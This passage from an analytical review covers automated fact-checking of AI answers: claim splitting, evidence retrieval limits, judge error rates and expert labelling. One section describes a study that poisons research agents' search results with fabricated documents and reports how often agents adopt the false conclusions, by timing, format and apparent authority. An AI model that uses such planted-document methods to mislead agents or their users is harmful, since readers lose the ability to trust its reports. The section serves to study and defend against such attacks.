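Checkers that skip opinions and advice can also skip facts by mistake. According to *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026), Metropolitansky and Larson's Claimify framework (2025) assesses whether each claim follows from the original text, whether it makes sense by itself, and whether the claims together cover the text's content. The coverage test matters for catching skipped facts because a splitter could pass the other two tests by extracting only a few easy claims.

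The splitter built by Magomere and colleagues first looks for a checkable statement in the sentence and returns nothing if there is none. It then tries to resolve unclear references, such as "she", using the question and up to two sentences on either side, and drops the sentence if it can't. This avoids guessing who "she" is, but a dropped sentence can't lower the score, so an answer may benefit from being vague.

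The *ElementCheck* system filters out subjective comments, instructions and phrases that only guide the reader through the text. Its tests also measure coverage, the share of sentences given a verdict among those that people identified as containing factual claims. Coverage averaged 80.9% with GPT-4o-mini and 93.6% with the larger Qwen3-235B. The main score multiplies coverage by balanced accuracy, so a checker can't improve it just by skipping difficult sentences.

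### Keeping details attached

Liu and colleagues keep the context but give credit for each part of a claim. Their TriQua method represents a claim as a core statement with qualifiers, such as a time or a condition. In the claim "France had a population of 64.5 million in 2026, excluding its overseas departments," the population figure is the core statement, and the year and the exclusion are qualifiers. The search uses the core statement and qualifiers together, and the judge marks any part that is wrong.

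The core statement counts as one unit, as does each qualifier, and repeated units count only once. For example, the core statement could be that Mara Lind won a medal, with the event and the year as qualifiers. If only the year were wrong, the answer would get credit for two units out of three, and the judge could still identify whose medal it was checking.

Liu and colleagues compared TriQua's scores with human scores for 157 ChatGPT biographies. With their main model, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore. Without partial credit, TriQua's difference rose to 9.2 points, so partial credit appears to explain its advantage. But the human scores also count small facts separately, which favours scoring with partial credit.

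In a test that supplied the evidence, splitting short claims with TriQua was no better than judging them whole. A 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model reached an F1 of 86.2% without splitting and 85.9% with it, while a smaller Qwen3.5 model reached 87.6% without splitting and 83.5% with it. Because the test involved no searching, it did not measure whether smaller claims help to find better evidence.

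### Splitting only some sentences

*ElementCheck* divides a sentence only if its structure looks complicated. A model lists the people, dates and other entities in the sentence and links each pair that takes part in a stated fact. If all the entities connect and no two are more than three links apart, the judge checks the sentence whole. Otherwise, it checks each linked pair alongside the full sentence. If the evidence refutes any pair, the sentence fails. If no pair is refuted but some remain undecided, the system writes fuller claims about those pairs and searches again.

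On 2,468 sentences that both systems covered, the new method and VeriScore were about equally good at separating supported sentences from the rest, with balanced accuracies of 73.8% and 74.4%. The new method did better when refuted and undecided sentences counted as separate categories, with 57.1% against VeriScore's 51.8%.

The second search seems to contribute more than the choice of which sentences to divide. In a version without that choice, adding the fuller claims and the second search raised balanced accuracy from 55.3% to 70.5%. In another test, choosing sentences by their structure gave 66.1%, while choosing the same number by simpler rules or at random gave 65.1% to 65.7%.

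### Training a splitter

Magomere and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to split sentences into claims, starting with about 13,700 examples generated by a much larger Llama model. After the two filtering steps, the model identifies relationships the claims need to preserve, such as cause or comparison, and then writes the claims.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produced several sets of claims for each sentence, and training favoured the sets that scored above the group's average. The score gave equal weight to correct formatting, the accuracy of the judge's verdict and a checklist of qualities such as clear references and necessary details. Lu and colleagues had instead rewarded their splitter when the verdict was confident, whether or not it was correct.

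| Splitter | Average F1 | Average number of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Magomere and colleagues | 71.8% | 8.1 |
| VeriScore's prompt | 69.8% | 8.3 |
| Lu and colleagues | 65.9% | 1.7 |
| FActScore's prompt | 65.5% | 22.9 |

The lead over VeriScore came from training. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model with the same step-by-step prompt scored 2.6 points lower, slightly below VeriScore. MiniCheck was the judge in both training and testing, so if Lu and colleagues are right that each judge has its own best claim size, some of the gain may disappear with a different judge.

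## How far does the quality of search evidence limit the verdicts?

The judge depends on what the search returns, however well the checker splits the answer into claims. If a search would return the same passages whether a claim is true or false, even a much better judge relying on those passages could only guess or abstain.

This limits accuracy. Let r be the share of claims for which decisive evidence reaches the judge. For the remaining claims, let g be the share that the judge would get right by always guessing the more common label. Even a judge that never misreads a passage can't be expected to exceed

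r + (1 − r) × g.

If r = 0.8 and g = 0.6, the limit is 92%. A judge can exceed this limit by using what it remembers from training, but then readers have no source to inspect.

The judge may not see evidence because nobody published it, the search doesn't cover the page it is on, the search covers the page but doesn't return it, or the returned text ends before the relevant passage.

### Evidence that never reaches the judge

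Suppose an answer says that traffic on Eastmere's side streets rose after the road charge began, but nobody counted the cars there. No search can settle this claim, so the right verdict is "not enough evidence". Such verdicts are common even when people do the checking. Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FaStfact*, had ten annotators check the claims in 400 long answers, sometimes with searches of their own. The annotators marked 9.0% of the claims as lacking enough evidence and 8.1% as refuted. They may have missed evidence for some of the undecided claims.

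In other cases, the evidence exists but isn't in the collection the checker searches. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that says Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. Wikipedia's page on the film confirms this, but FActScore rejects the claim because it checks only the page on Flaherty, which doesn't confirm it.

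The checker built by Zhao and colleagues starts with one Wikipedia page and searches Google only for claims that the page doesn't support. They compared three checkers with human annotators who had full access to the web, using 786 claims from biographies. Their checker agreed with the majority of annotators on 89.3% of claims, SAFE on 84.5% and FActScore on 70.0%. The comparison is a little unfair to FActScore, which only checks whether Wikipedia supports a claim.

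Web searches have gaps too, since some pages sit behind paywalls or block automated visitors. The evaluator in *LongSearchEval* (2026) opens only the pages that a report cites for a claim. It puts the claim in a separate category if every cited page fails to open because of a timeout, blocking or a similar problem. Fabricated addresses don't count as access failures, and neither do pages that open but don't support the claim. This distinction is sensible because a blocked page provides no evidence about the claim, while a fabricated address is an error in the report.

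The search may miss evidence even when the collection contains it. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the invented claim "The founder of Acme was born in France". Confirming it takes three passages, which state that Mira founded Acme, that Mira was born in Alder and that Alder is a city in France. The last passage shares only the word "France" with the claim, so a search that uses the claim as its query could easily miss it. Sending more queries doesn't always help. SAFE sends five per claim by default, and Zhao and colleagues found that many of the results were duplicates.

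### Snippets and whole pages

The search may also return the right page but show the judge too little of it. Wan and colleagues found that the previews VeriScore's judge reads average about 24 words, while the full pages average about 7,054.

One example is the claim that the global smartphone market grew 27% annually from 2010 to 2015. VeriScore found search previews that mentioned growth of more than 5% in the United States, 17.9% for all mobile phones in late 2010 and a forecast of 9.8% for 2015. None of these figures covered the right market and period, so VeriScore's verdict was "not enough evidence". FaStfact downloaded full pages, one of which had a table showing that yearly smartphone sales rose from 297 million in 2010 to 1,424 million in 2015. Its judge calculated that growth had slowed from 59% in the first year to 14% in the last, and marked the claim as refuted. The claim is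 also wrong if 27% is read as an average compound rate, which was about 37% a year.

FaStfact cuts the downloaded pages into overlapping passages and gives the judge the ones that best match the claim's wording. The judge can label the claim as supported, refuted, unverifiable, lacking enough evidence or having conflicting evidence. The final score counts the last two as unsupported.

Wan and colleagues ran FaStfact and four older checkers on the same answers with the same underlying model. They scored them with a version of F1@K in which K is the number of claims that annotators thought a checker should extract from each answer. A checker's score drops if it finds more or fewer supported claims than K.

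| Checker | Score for the answers | Average error in the number of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.792 | – |
| FaStfact | 0.780 | 3.4 |
| VeriScore | 0.899 | 7.3 |
| FActScore's method with Google search | 0.919 | 21.3 |
| SAFE | 0.960 | 14.3 |
| FacTool | 0.987 | 9.1 |

All four older checkers scored the answers well above the human-derived value. Short previews probably don't explain this, because a judge with too little evidence should reject more claims and so lower the score. The older checkers may have extracted too many easy claims, or their judges may have accepted claims too readily.

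FaStfact's lead is also less secure than it looks in the table. The annotators produced the human values by correcting FaStfact's output, which probably pulled those values towards its results. Its close match hides larger errors that partly cancel out. Its score was too high on biographies (0.677, against a human value of 0.522) and too low on a set of general questions and essays (0.774, against 0.889).

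The comparison also doesn't show how much the whole pages contributed, because FaStfact extracts claims differently and skips the search when the model is confident enough in its own memory. It skipped the search for about 66% of the claims in GPT-4o's answers, so downloaded pages could have affected only the other third.

### Following the evidence to the verdict

Pavlíček and colleagues tracked known evidence through each stage of a checker to find out whether errors come from the search or from later stages. The search starts from a *store*, the collection of text available to it, and returns up to 40 candidate passages. A selection step puts at most eight of them into a *packet*, and the judge reads only the packet and the claim. Validation rules can then replace a "supported" or "refuted" verdict with "not enough information" if the judge's reply doesn't back it up properly.

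The study used 293 claims from three public collections. FEVER supplied 100, and FEVER 2.0, which contains claims written to fool checking software, supplied 93. The other 100 came from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence from the web. One model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, judged the claims and directed the more elaborate searches.

The researchers checked every claim twice. They first used small stores that held only evidence chosen by the datasets' annotators. There were 46 passages for FEVER and 52 for FEVER 2.0, and each AVeriTeC claim had its own store of one to ten questions and answers. They then used the full collections of 5.4 million Wikipedia pages and about 73,000 archived web documents.

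| Accuracy with one search | Small stores | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 81.0% | 62.0% |
| FEVER 2.0 | 74.2% | 57.0% |
| AVeriTeC | 65.0% | 36.0% |

With the small stores, a single search returned complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The checker still got 62 of those 228 claims wrong. In 56 cases the complete evidence was in the packet, so more searching could not have added anything the annotators considered necessary.

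Many of these errors were abstentions. The checker answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted, even though the packet had complete evidence for 33 of them. The judge itself abstained on 15. For example, it had a passage describing *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as science fiction but did not conclude that the film wasn't horror.

In the other 18 cases, a rule overturned the judge's verdict. In one, the claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge found the right sentence and correctly reasoned that the claim was refuted, but entered "supported". Because no passage supported the claim, a rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

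The most harmful rule was meant for claims about what someone said. Words such as "said" and "declared" trigger it, but so did the noun "states" in the claim "35% of revenue goes to states". Seven of the ten verdicts this rule overturned had been correct. Overall, the rules reduced the number of correct AVeriTeC verdicts from 71 to 65.

The same kinds of error appeared when Pavlíček and colleagues gave identical packets to ten judges from eight model families. Each judge left 17 to 82 of 215 claims undecided even though the annotators had marked them as supported or refuted. Larger models didn't reliably do better. However, the researchers hadn't traced the evidence in these packets, so some of the abstentions may have been justified.

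### What changes with a full collection

With the full collections, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points. The next table covers only the claims with known evidence and shows where the first error occurred.

| Where the problem first appeared | Errors with small stores | Errors with full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Some evidence missing from the store | 0 | 37 |
| Evidence in the store, but not all found | 0 | 28 |
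| Evidence found, but some left out of the packet | 2 | 3 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Complete evidence in the packet, wrong verdict | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

The Wikipedia results suggest that missing evidence doesn't explain the whole drop in accuracy. The search found complete evidence for fewer FEVER and FEVER 2.0 claims than before, yet the number of errors on claims with evidence stayed at 27. Nearly all the extra errors were on claims that the annotators had marked "not enough information". With the small stores, the checker had been right on 49 of these 65 claims, often because the store held nothing on the subject. With all of Wikipedia, it found related pages, usually labelled the claim supported or refuted, and was right on only 14. Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check whether any of the new verdicts were justified.

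The AVeriTeC results are harder to interpret because the form of the evidence changed along with the amount. The small stores held answers that annotators had written after reading the sources, while the full collections held the text of web pages. The collections contained every cited page for only 39 of the 99 claims where annotators had cited one. Even on those 39, the number of correct verdicts fell from 26 with the small stores to 13 with the full collections. The checker rarely got all the cited pages into the packet, and when it did, it may still have picked the wrong passages from them.

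The researchers then tried more thorough ways of searching. In one, the model reviewed the packet and searched again if something seemed missing. In another, it wrote several questions in advance and searched for each. In a third, it acted as an agent, choosing its own searches and which pages to read. All used more model calls than a single search, and none recovered the lost accuracy.

The agent scored 4 points higher than a single search on FEVER and 6 points higher on AVeriTeC, but 5 points lower on FEVER 2.0. All three differences could be due to chance. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, it scored 1.5 points lower than a single search, with a 95% interval from 5.2 points lower to 2.1 points higher. It also put complete evidence in the packet for fewer claims than the single search did, partly because it sometimes found the evidence but left it out. In a rerun meant to reduce random variation,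 the simpler method of reviewing the packet gained 1 to 4 points, still far less than the drop.

Both halves of the study are needed to decide what to improve. The small stores show that a checker can have the right evidence and still fail, so its developer may need to fix the judge or the rules. But nearly any search would have found the evidence in these stores, so they reveal almost nothing about search methods, and someone who tested only with them might conclude that search hardly matters. In the full collections, a better search can find evidence that a worse one misses, and the judge also receives pages that look relevant but don't settle the claim. Someone who tested only with these collections might overlook the damage done by the rules.

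Pavlíček and colleagues warn against generalising beyond their claims and stores. They used all 293 claims while developing the system, so the accuracy figures may not carry over to new claims. A larger model might plan its searches better. They also didn't search the live web, where a checker would meet additional pages written after the claim or meant to mislead it. The judge sometimes gave different verdicts on identical input, so small differences mean little. When they repeated the single search on the full collections, 32 of the 293 verdicts changed.

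### When sources disagree

Sometimes the search finds relevant sources that disagree. A council report might put the first-year fall in Eastmere's traffic at 14%, while a university study puts it at 6%. AVeriTeC has a separate label for claims with conflicting evidence or cherry-picked facts, alongside "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence".

Claims with conflicting evidence are difficult for checkers to label. Pavlíček and colleagues report that no system in the second AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 out of 1 on these claims or on claims without enough evidence. Their own test had only six claims with conflicting evidence. A single search led to the right verdict on none of the six with the small stores and on one with the full collections.

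A judge also has to recognise when sources only seem to conflict. The growth figures in the smartphone previews looked inconsistent but covered different countries, products and years. The two Eastmere figures could both be right if the council counted cars in the centre and the university included the ring road.

Real conflicts seem to be rare in the kinds of answers Wan and colleagues studied, where annotators applied the conflict label to only 1.3% of claims.

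### Pages that are wrong or out of date

A judge can also read the evidence correctly and still accept a false claim because the page is wrong. The web page that helped refute the smartphone claim states elsewhere that manufacturers shipped 43 billion smartphones in 2023, but its own table lists sales of about 1.34 billion for that year. A judge that saw only the first passage could reasonably mark a claim of 43 billion as supported.

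Old pages cause similar errors. If Eastmere set its charge for drivers at £4 in 2019 and raised it to £6 in 2024, the 2019 announcement still seems to support the claim that drivers pay £4. The judge can catch the mistake only if it sees the page's date and has reason to suspect a later change.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested how easily false pages mislead research agents, which search the web over many steps and then write a report. For each of 100 research tasks, they had a model make up a false conclusion and generate documents supporting it. They checked against authoritative sources that each conclusion was false. The documents were written as papers, news stories, blog posts or forum posts and appeared to come from institutions with high, medium or low authority. Five models with web search checked each document, and the researchers kept only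 those that all five judged misleading. After a further manual check, 5,933 remained.

The question in one task was how to model an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain. According to the false documents, a program called Gaussian 23 had a new setting that solved the problem, and 92% of research groups in the field had adopted it. Claims like this are hard to refute by searching, because few people would publish a page to say that a particular setting doesn't exist.

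Zhu and colleagues added the documents directly to the search results of two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, without putting anything online. They ran each agent with three different models and counted the reports that presented the false conclusion as true, excluding those that only mentioned it or argued against it.

No report reached the false conclusion without the false documents, but an average of 54.7% did when one false document was available. The average was 61.0% with three documents and 58.3% with five, so the first accounted for most of the effect. Its position in the search results made little difference, but presentation mattered more. With three documents from seemingly authoritative institutions, 61.0% of reports adopted the false conclusion when the documents looked like papers and 37.5% when they looked like forum posts.

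Timing had the largest effect. When false documents appeared in the first search, 40.5% of reports adopted their conclusion, compared with 85.5% when they appeared just before the agent wrote its report. By then, the agent had no searches left to find evidence against them.

The researchers also tested Gemini Deep Research, Google's commercial agent. They couldn't alter its search results, so they supplied the false documents as files and left its normal web search on. It adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one false document and 54% with three. When the false documents came from low-authority sources, the rate was only 8%.

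### Can more checking catch a false page?

Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on DeerFlow. One added an instruction to treat retrieved information as unverified until a primary source or independent reliable sources supported it. The other added a second agent that went through the finished report claim by claim, searched for evidence on the important claims, and corrected, qualified or removed those that failed. The second agent used the same search results as the first agent, including the false documents.

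| Defence | Reports adopting the false conclusion, across three models |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Added instruction | 37–57% |
| Claim-by-claim check | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Both defences helped, but the results depended heavily on the model. For Intern-S1-Pro, 57% of reports adopted the false conclusion with the instruction alone and 58% with the claim-by-claim check alone, but 62% with both. The researchers suggest that the second agent may have found the same false documents and accepted them.

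The three models that ran the open-source agents were among the five that had judged every document misleading in the earlier check, so they could evidently recognise the documents when asked to examine them one at a time. But the earlier check was also easier, because the false documents weren't online and a web search couldn't return others that agreed with them. In the defence test, a search on the same claim could return two or three false documents that agreed with each other.

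In practice, searching again helps only if it can reach better evidence than the first search did.

### Why agreement between pages can mislead

Several pages that agree may all have got their information from one source. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false before the search, and each page that supports it is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One such page raises the probability that the claim is true to 80%. Three independent pages raise it to about 98%, because the odds become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1. But if two of the pages copied the third, the probability should stay at 80%.

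Duplicate pages can change a verdict when a checker combines evidence. In the FactReasoner example described earlier, a supporting page of strength 0.8 and a contradicting page of strength 0.9, both treated as certainly true, gave the claim a probability of 0.31, so the checker rejected it. A copy of the supporting page adds no new information. But if the search returns one and the calculation counts it as separate evidence, the weight for the claim being true becomes 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.064, and the weight for it being false becomes 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.036. The probability rises to 0.64, and the checker accepts the claim.

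It can be hard to see that sources share an origin, even when nobody is trying to deceive. FaStfact gave its judge ten passages about the smartphone claim, but eight came from one web page and two from one academic paper. The web page cites the statistics site Statista for its sales table, and the paper cites the research firm Gartner for its figures. Both give sales of about 122 million phones in 2007 and 1.4 billion in 2015, so their figures may well come from the same original count.

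The documents made by Zhu and colleagues show how misleading such agreement can be. For each task, they appeared to come from as many as 15 institutions, but they all repeated one invented conclusion. Comparing the wording wouldn't necessarily reveal a common source, because a paper and a forum post can give the same figure in very different language. Matching figures don't prove a common source either, since independent measurements can also agree. To distinguish copied figures from independent ones, a checker would have to find out where each page got its figure.

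## How accurate are the verdicts, and how is that known?

Even with good evidence, a checker can reject a true claim or accept a false one. These mistakes move an answer's score in opposite directions, so they can cancel out and leave the score right even when many of the verdicts are wrong.

### How mistakes change the score

Suppose that a share t of an answer's claims is true, and that the checker accepts true claims with probability a and false ones with probability b. The expected score is

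ta + (1 − t)b.

Suppose a checker accepts 90% of true claims and 40% of false ones, and an answer contains 100 claims, 80 of them true. On average, the checker accepts 72 true claims and 8 false ones. The answer's score is therefore 0.80, which matches the share of its claims that are true, even though 8 of the 20 rejected claims are true.

| Share of claims that are true | Expected score | Share of rejected claims that are true |
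|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.875 | 76% |
| 80% | 0.80 | 40% |
| 60% | 0.70 | 20% |

The true gap between the last two answers is 20 points, but the gap between their scores is only 10. The formula can be rewritten as b + t(a − b), so any difference in t is multiplied by a − b, here 0.5. If a and b are the same for two models, someone grading them would still rank them correctly on average but would understate the difference. Testing more answers reduces random error but doesn't remove this distortion.

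The last column matters more for correcting single claims. Deleting every rejected claim from the answer that is 80% true would raise its accuracy to 90%, but it would also remove 8 true claims and leave 8 false ones. A larger share of rejections are mistakes when the original answer is more accurate.

Comparing two drafts is harder than comparing two models because each draft has few claims. Suppose two drafts have 20 claims each, 16 true in one and 12 in the other. If the checker's mistakes are independent, the worse draft gets the higher score roughly one time in seven and ties about as often.

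### Correcting a score with human labels

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect judge overrates weak models and underrates strong ones. With the error rates above, the crossover is at 80% true, which is why the first answer's score came out right. They recommend estimating a and b from a sample that people have labelled, then reversing the formula:

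t = (score − b) / (a − b).

A score of 0.70 becomes (0.70 − 0.40) / 0.5 = 0.60. This estimate can still be imprecise. With 100 true and 100 false claims in the labelled sample, the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives a 95% interval of about 0.50 to 0.70, even if the score comes from a huge number of claims. The correction also applies only to the average and can't identify which verdicts were wrong.

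*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this correction to a classifier that looked for similar pairs of points in reviews of scientific papers. The classifier found 61 of 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of 94 pairs that were not similar. The paper uses those rates to correct its results for 65,704 pairs. This assumes that the rates are the same across all those pairs.

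That assumption can fail when the answers come from different models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), two judges graded a Gemma model's and a Qwen model's answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. On the biology questions, a − b for the Mistral judge was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. In one comparison, applying a single pair of error rates to both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction.

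The same can happen without any correction. Suppose 80% of one model's claims are true and 75% of another's are, but the second model's errors sound more plausible, so the checker accepts 70% of them, compared with 40% of the first model's errors. If the checker still accepts 90% of true claims (*a* = 0.9), the first model scores 0.80 and the second 0.85.

### SAFE and the crowd annotators

In 2024, Wei and colleagues made an early attempt to measure the accuracy of a checker, SAFE. They ran it on about 16,000 facts from the FActScore biographies, which human annotators had already labeled. SAFE agreed with the annotators on 72% of them. The researchers then looked up the facts in a random sample of 100 disagreements and treated their own verdicts as correct. SAFE was right in 76 cases and the annotators in 19.

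If every label that SAFE and the annotators agreed on were correct, SAFE's overall accuracy would be about 93% and the annotators' about 77%. But the researchers checked only disagreements, so they would not have found any fact that both SAFE and the annotators labeled incorrectly.

The comparison was also uneven, because the annotators had worked from Wikipedia while SAFE and the researchers could use Google. Some of SAFE's wins may reflect better access to evidence rather than better judgement. SAFE agreed with annotators more often in the later comparison by Zhao and colleagues, where the annotators could use the whole web.

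SAFE beat crowd workers, which shows that software can label short facts about people with Wikipedia pages at least as well as they did. The result doesn't show how SAFE compares with a specialist, how well it handles technical claims, or whether its verdicts are good enough to decide what to delete from a single answer.

### Testing the experts

Specialists also make mistakes when they check claims. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, measured how many by including claims of known status among those they gave specialists to check, without revealing which ones they were. The claims were sentences from reports written by AI research agents.

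The experts were PhD students with first-author publications in fields such as public health and control theory. Each expert proposed research questions, three AI systems wrote reports on them, and the expert then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The researchers sampled sentences from each report, favouring those that were important or likely to be wrong.

The final test set had 621 claims from 15 reports, including 143 hidden ones. The researchers made 120 of these by inserting an error into a real sentence. One edit swapped the findings of two papers. Another changed "about one" resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300, and a third presented one of several factors behind students' listening scores as the main one. The other 23 were narrow statements that they had confirmed against the cited source.

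The experts knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. The tests contained 143 claims, of which 120 were planted errors and 23 were supported. Working without AI verdicts, the experts judged 87 claims (60.8%) correctly and 56 incorrectly. They accepted between 33 planted errors (if they got all 23 supported claims wrong) and 56 (if they got all the supported claims right). So b, the share of planted errors they accepted, was between 0.28 and 0.47.

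This figure shows that one expert's label is a weak standard for grading a checker, because when the checker's verdict differs from the label, the label may be wrong. It doesn't measure the experts' accuracy on a typical report, since most of the hidden claims contained errors designed to look credible.

### Letting a checker dispute the labels

Huang and colleagues therefore made the labels revisable. When a checker's verdict differs from the label, it must come with evidence and reasons. An expert compares these with the reasons for the existing label and changes the label if the checker's case is stronger. The researchers score the checker only after this review. They ran three rounds, each with a stronger checker, and told the experts that both the checker and their own earlier labels could be wrong.

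| Round | Checker disputing the labels | Experts' accuracy on hidden claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% |

In the first round, the experts corrected their own mistake after seeing a correct verdict from the checker on 22.4% of the hidden claims. On another 13.3%, they kept a correct label even though the checker's verdict was wrong. The checker misled them on 2.8%. The experts and the checker, whose own accuracy was about 73%, did better together than either did alone.

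Some of the improvement may have come from the experts seeing the same claims again in every round. The three rounds took only about a third of the experts' total time because there were fewer disputes with each round.

### How DeepFact's checker performed

Huang and colleagues' checker, DeepFact-Eval, uses the whole report as context for a claim. It then searches for documents, summarises them and asks follow-up questions about details the summaries leave out. If the evidence still seems insufficient, it searches again.

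The next table compares it with three other checkers on the 621 test claims. "False" here covers both contradicted and inconclusive claims. The last column is calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall that Huang and colleagues report.

| Checker | Accuracy | True claims accepted (a) | False claims accepted (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37% | about 23% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 41% | about 20% |
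| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 99% | about 78% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88% | about 23% |

All four used GPT-4.1. With GPT-5, DeepFact-Eval reached 87.2%.

Accuracy alone would be misleading here. GPT-Researcher is 13 points more accurate than SAFE, but the share of true claims accepted minus the share of false claims accepted (a − b) is about 0.21 for both, so their scores would shrink real differences between reports equally. SAFE rejects most true claims, while GPT-Researcher accepts most false ones, which lowers accuracy less because about 61% of the claims were labelled "supported". Accepting every claim would have been more accurate than using either SAFE or VeriScore.

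Huang and colleagues judged whole sentences, so SAFE's result doesn't mean that 44% of its individual verdicts were wrong. SAFE splits each sentence into smaller claims, and a sentence failed if any of its claims failed. If a true sentence contains four claims and SAFE accepts each independently with probability 0.8, the sentence passes 41% of the time.

DeepFact-Eval had an advantage over the others, because it had proposed revisions to the labels in the second and third rounds. An expert had to approve each change, but the final labels may still lean towards its way of searching and reasoning. The hidden claims have known answers that don't depend on the checker, but these claims make up less than a quarter of the test.

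Huang and colleagues also tested DeepFact-Eval on older collections that it hadn't helped label. It matched 84.6% of the labels in a sample from SciFact, a set of scientific claims. After reviewing the 29 disagreements, they raised the estimate to 94.7%. In 12 of the 29, the evidence in the collection didn't justify the label, and they counted these in the checker's favour. Like the SAFE study, this review covered only disagreements, so it could only raise the checker's estimated accuracy.

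### Errors on claims known to be supported

Another way to avoid doubtful labels is to use claims whose correct verdict is known from how they were made. In *Peerify*, Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) studied whether models can check statements in peer reviews against the paper under review. For one subset, PaperSourced, they extracted 500 claims from the papers themselves, so the correct verdict was always "supported". Five judges reading retrieved passages got 74% to 90% right, depending on the judge and the search method.

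The researchers inspected 150 of the errors, 30 from each judge:

| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The judge had the right passage but was too strict about a detail | 55.3% |
| The search missed the supporting passage | 36.0% |
| The judge's output was unreadable | 8.7% |

In one case, GPT-5-mini called a claim about several compression techniques only partially supported because it thought the list was incomplete.

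The first two causes may be less distinct than they appear in the table. The o4-mini model judged 90.4% of the claims correctly with its best search method and 98.8% when the researchers gave it the correct evidence, so better evidence removed most of its errors. Some verdicts that looked too strict may have been reasonable given passages that left out a detail.

Every claim in this subset is supported, so it can reveal only wrongly rejected claims. It cannot reveal *false support*, in which the checker marks an unsupported claim as supported, and a checker that accepted everything would score 100%. A small Qwen model beat GPT-5-mini on the subset, averaging 85.2% to 83.1%. On real reviewers' claims with labels based on the paper, the Qwen model scored 17.0% and GPT-5-mini scored 37.9% when both read the full text.

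Judges can be overconfident as well as too cautious. *Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models tended to avoid the label "not enough info" and give overconfident verdicts instead. Loosening the instructions because of the PaperSourced errors could make this problem worse.

Peerify's other subsets contain real reviewers' claims, but their labels are harder to interpret. Each of the 800 claims has one label based on the authors' reply to the reviewer and another based on the paper. The two labels match for 21.9% of claims, close to the roughly 20% expected if the same labels were paired at random.

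When the judges read retrieved passages, they matched at most 32% of the labels based on authors' replies. This is a poor measure of how well they read evidence, because they saw the paper but not the reply, and authors may concede a point that their paper doesn't settle or dispute one that it seems to support.

### Errors shared by the writer and the judge

A model that has learned something false may write it in an answer and then accept it when acting as the judge. Two models from the same family may share such errors because their developers trained them on similar data.

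Suppose that a judge accepts 80% of false claims that match its own mistaken beliefs and 20% of other false claims. If half of an answer's false claims match those beliefs, b, the share of false claims the judge accepts, rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Out of 20 false claims, 10 survive the check on average, and 8 of those match the judge's beliefs. The same judge would probably miss most of those 8 again on a second run. A test using errors that humans planted might not reveal the problem, because it could put b close to 0.2.

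Retrieved evidence should reduce the risk that the judge accepts an error it shares with the model that wrote the answer, since a retrieved passage can contradict the error. The risk is greater for checkers such as FaStfact, which skip the search when the judge is confident, because the shared error may be the reason for that confidence.

There is little direct evidence on how much it matters in claim checking whether the judge and the model it grades come from the same family. Fiedler's study comes close to testing this, because one of its judges was a Gemma model grading another Gemma model's answers. In biology, a − b for that judge was 0.18 on Gemma's answers and 0.53 on Qwen's. The Mistral judge showed nearly the same pattern, with 0.09 and 0.38, so Gemma's answers were probably harder for any judge to grade, and the gap is weak evidence that the Gemma judge overlooked its own family's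 errors. In mathematics, the Gemma judge did about equally well on both models' answers.

DeepFact included reports from OpenAI, Google and Qwen systems and ran its checker with models from all three families, but its main results pool the reports. A better test would have judges from several families check the same answers with the same evidence. It would measure whether each judge accepts more of its own family's false claims than the other judges do.

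Shared errors can also get into the labels that researchers use to test checkers. In Peerify, GPT-5-mini and a Claude model separately labelled the reviewers' claims and agreed on 57% to 60% of them. A person settled only the disagreements, so if both models gave a claim the same wrong label, that label would have been kept.

In an audit of 300 claims, the automatic labels matched those of two human annotators 90.3% of the time, which is somewhat reassuring. However, the audit seems to cover only the labels based on authors' replies, because it includes 117 claims labeled "partially supported", while the whole set of labels based on the papers has only 93.

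DeepFact's procedure has a similar gap. A checker disputes a label only when its own verdict differs, so a wrong label goes unchallenged if the checker makes the same mistake. In the first round, the expert and the checker were both wrong on 11.2% of the hidden claims. The researchers could count these shared errors only because they already knew the answers.

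## Does a citation show that a claim in a research report has been checked?

Readers can use the citations in an AI agent's research report to find its sources, but the citations don't show that anyone has compared each sentence with the page it cites. An agent can link a sentence to a page that doesn't support it.

### Four questions about a cited sentence

A citation's link can work but lead to an irrelevant page. A relevant page may not support the cited sentence, and a sentence that the page does support may still be false.

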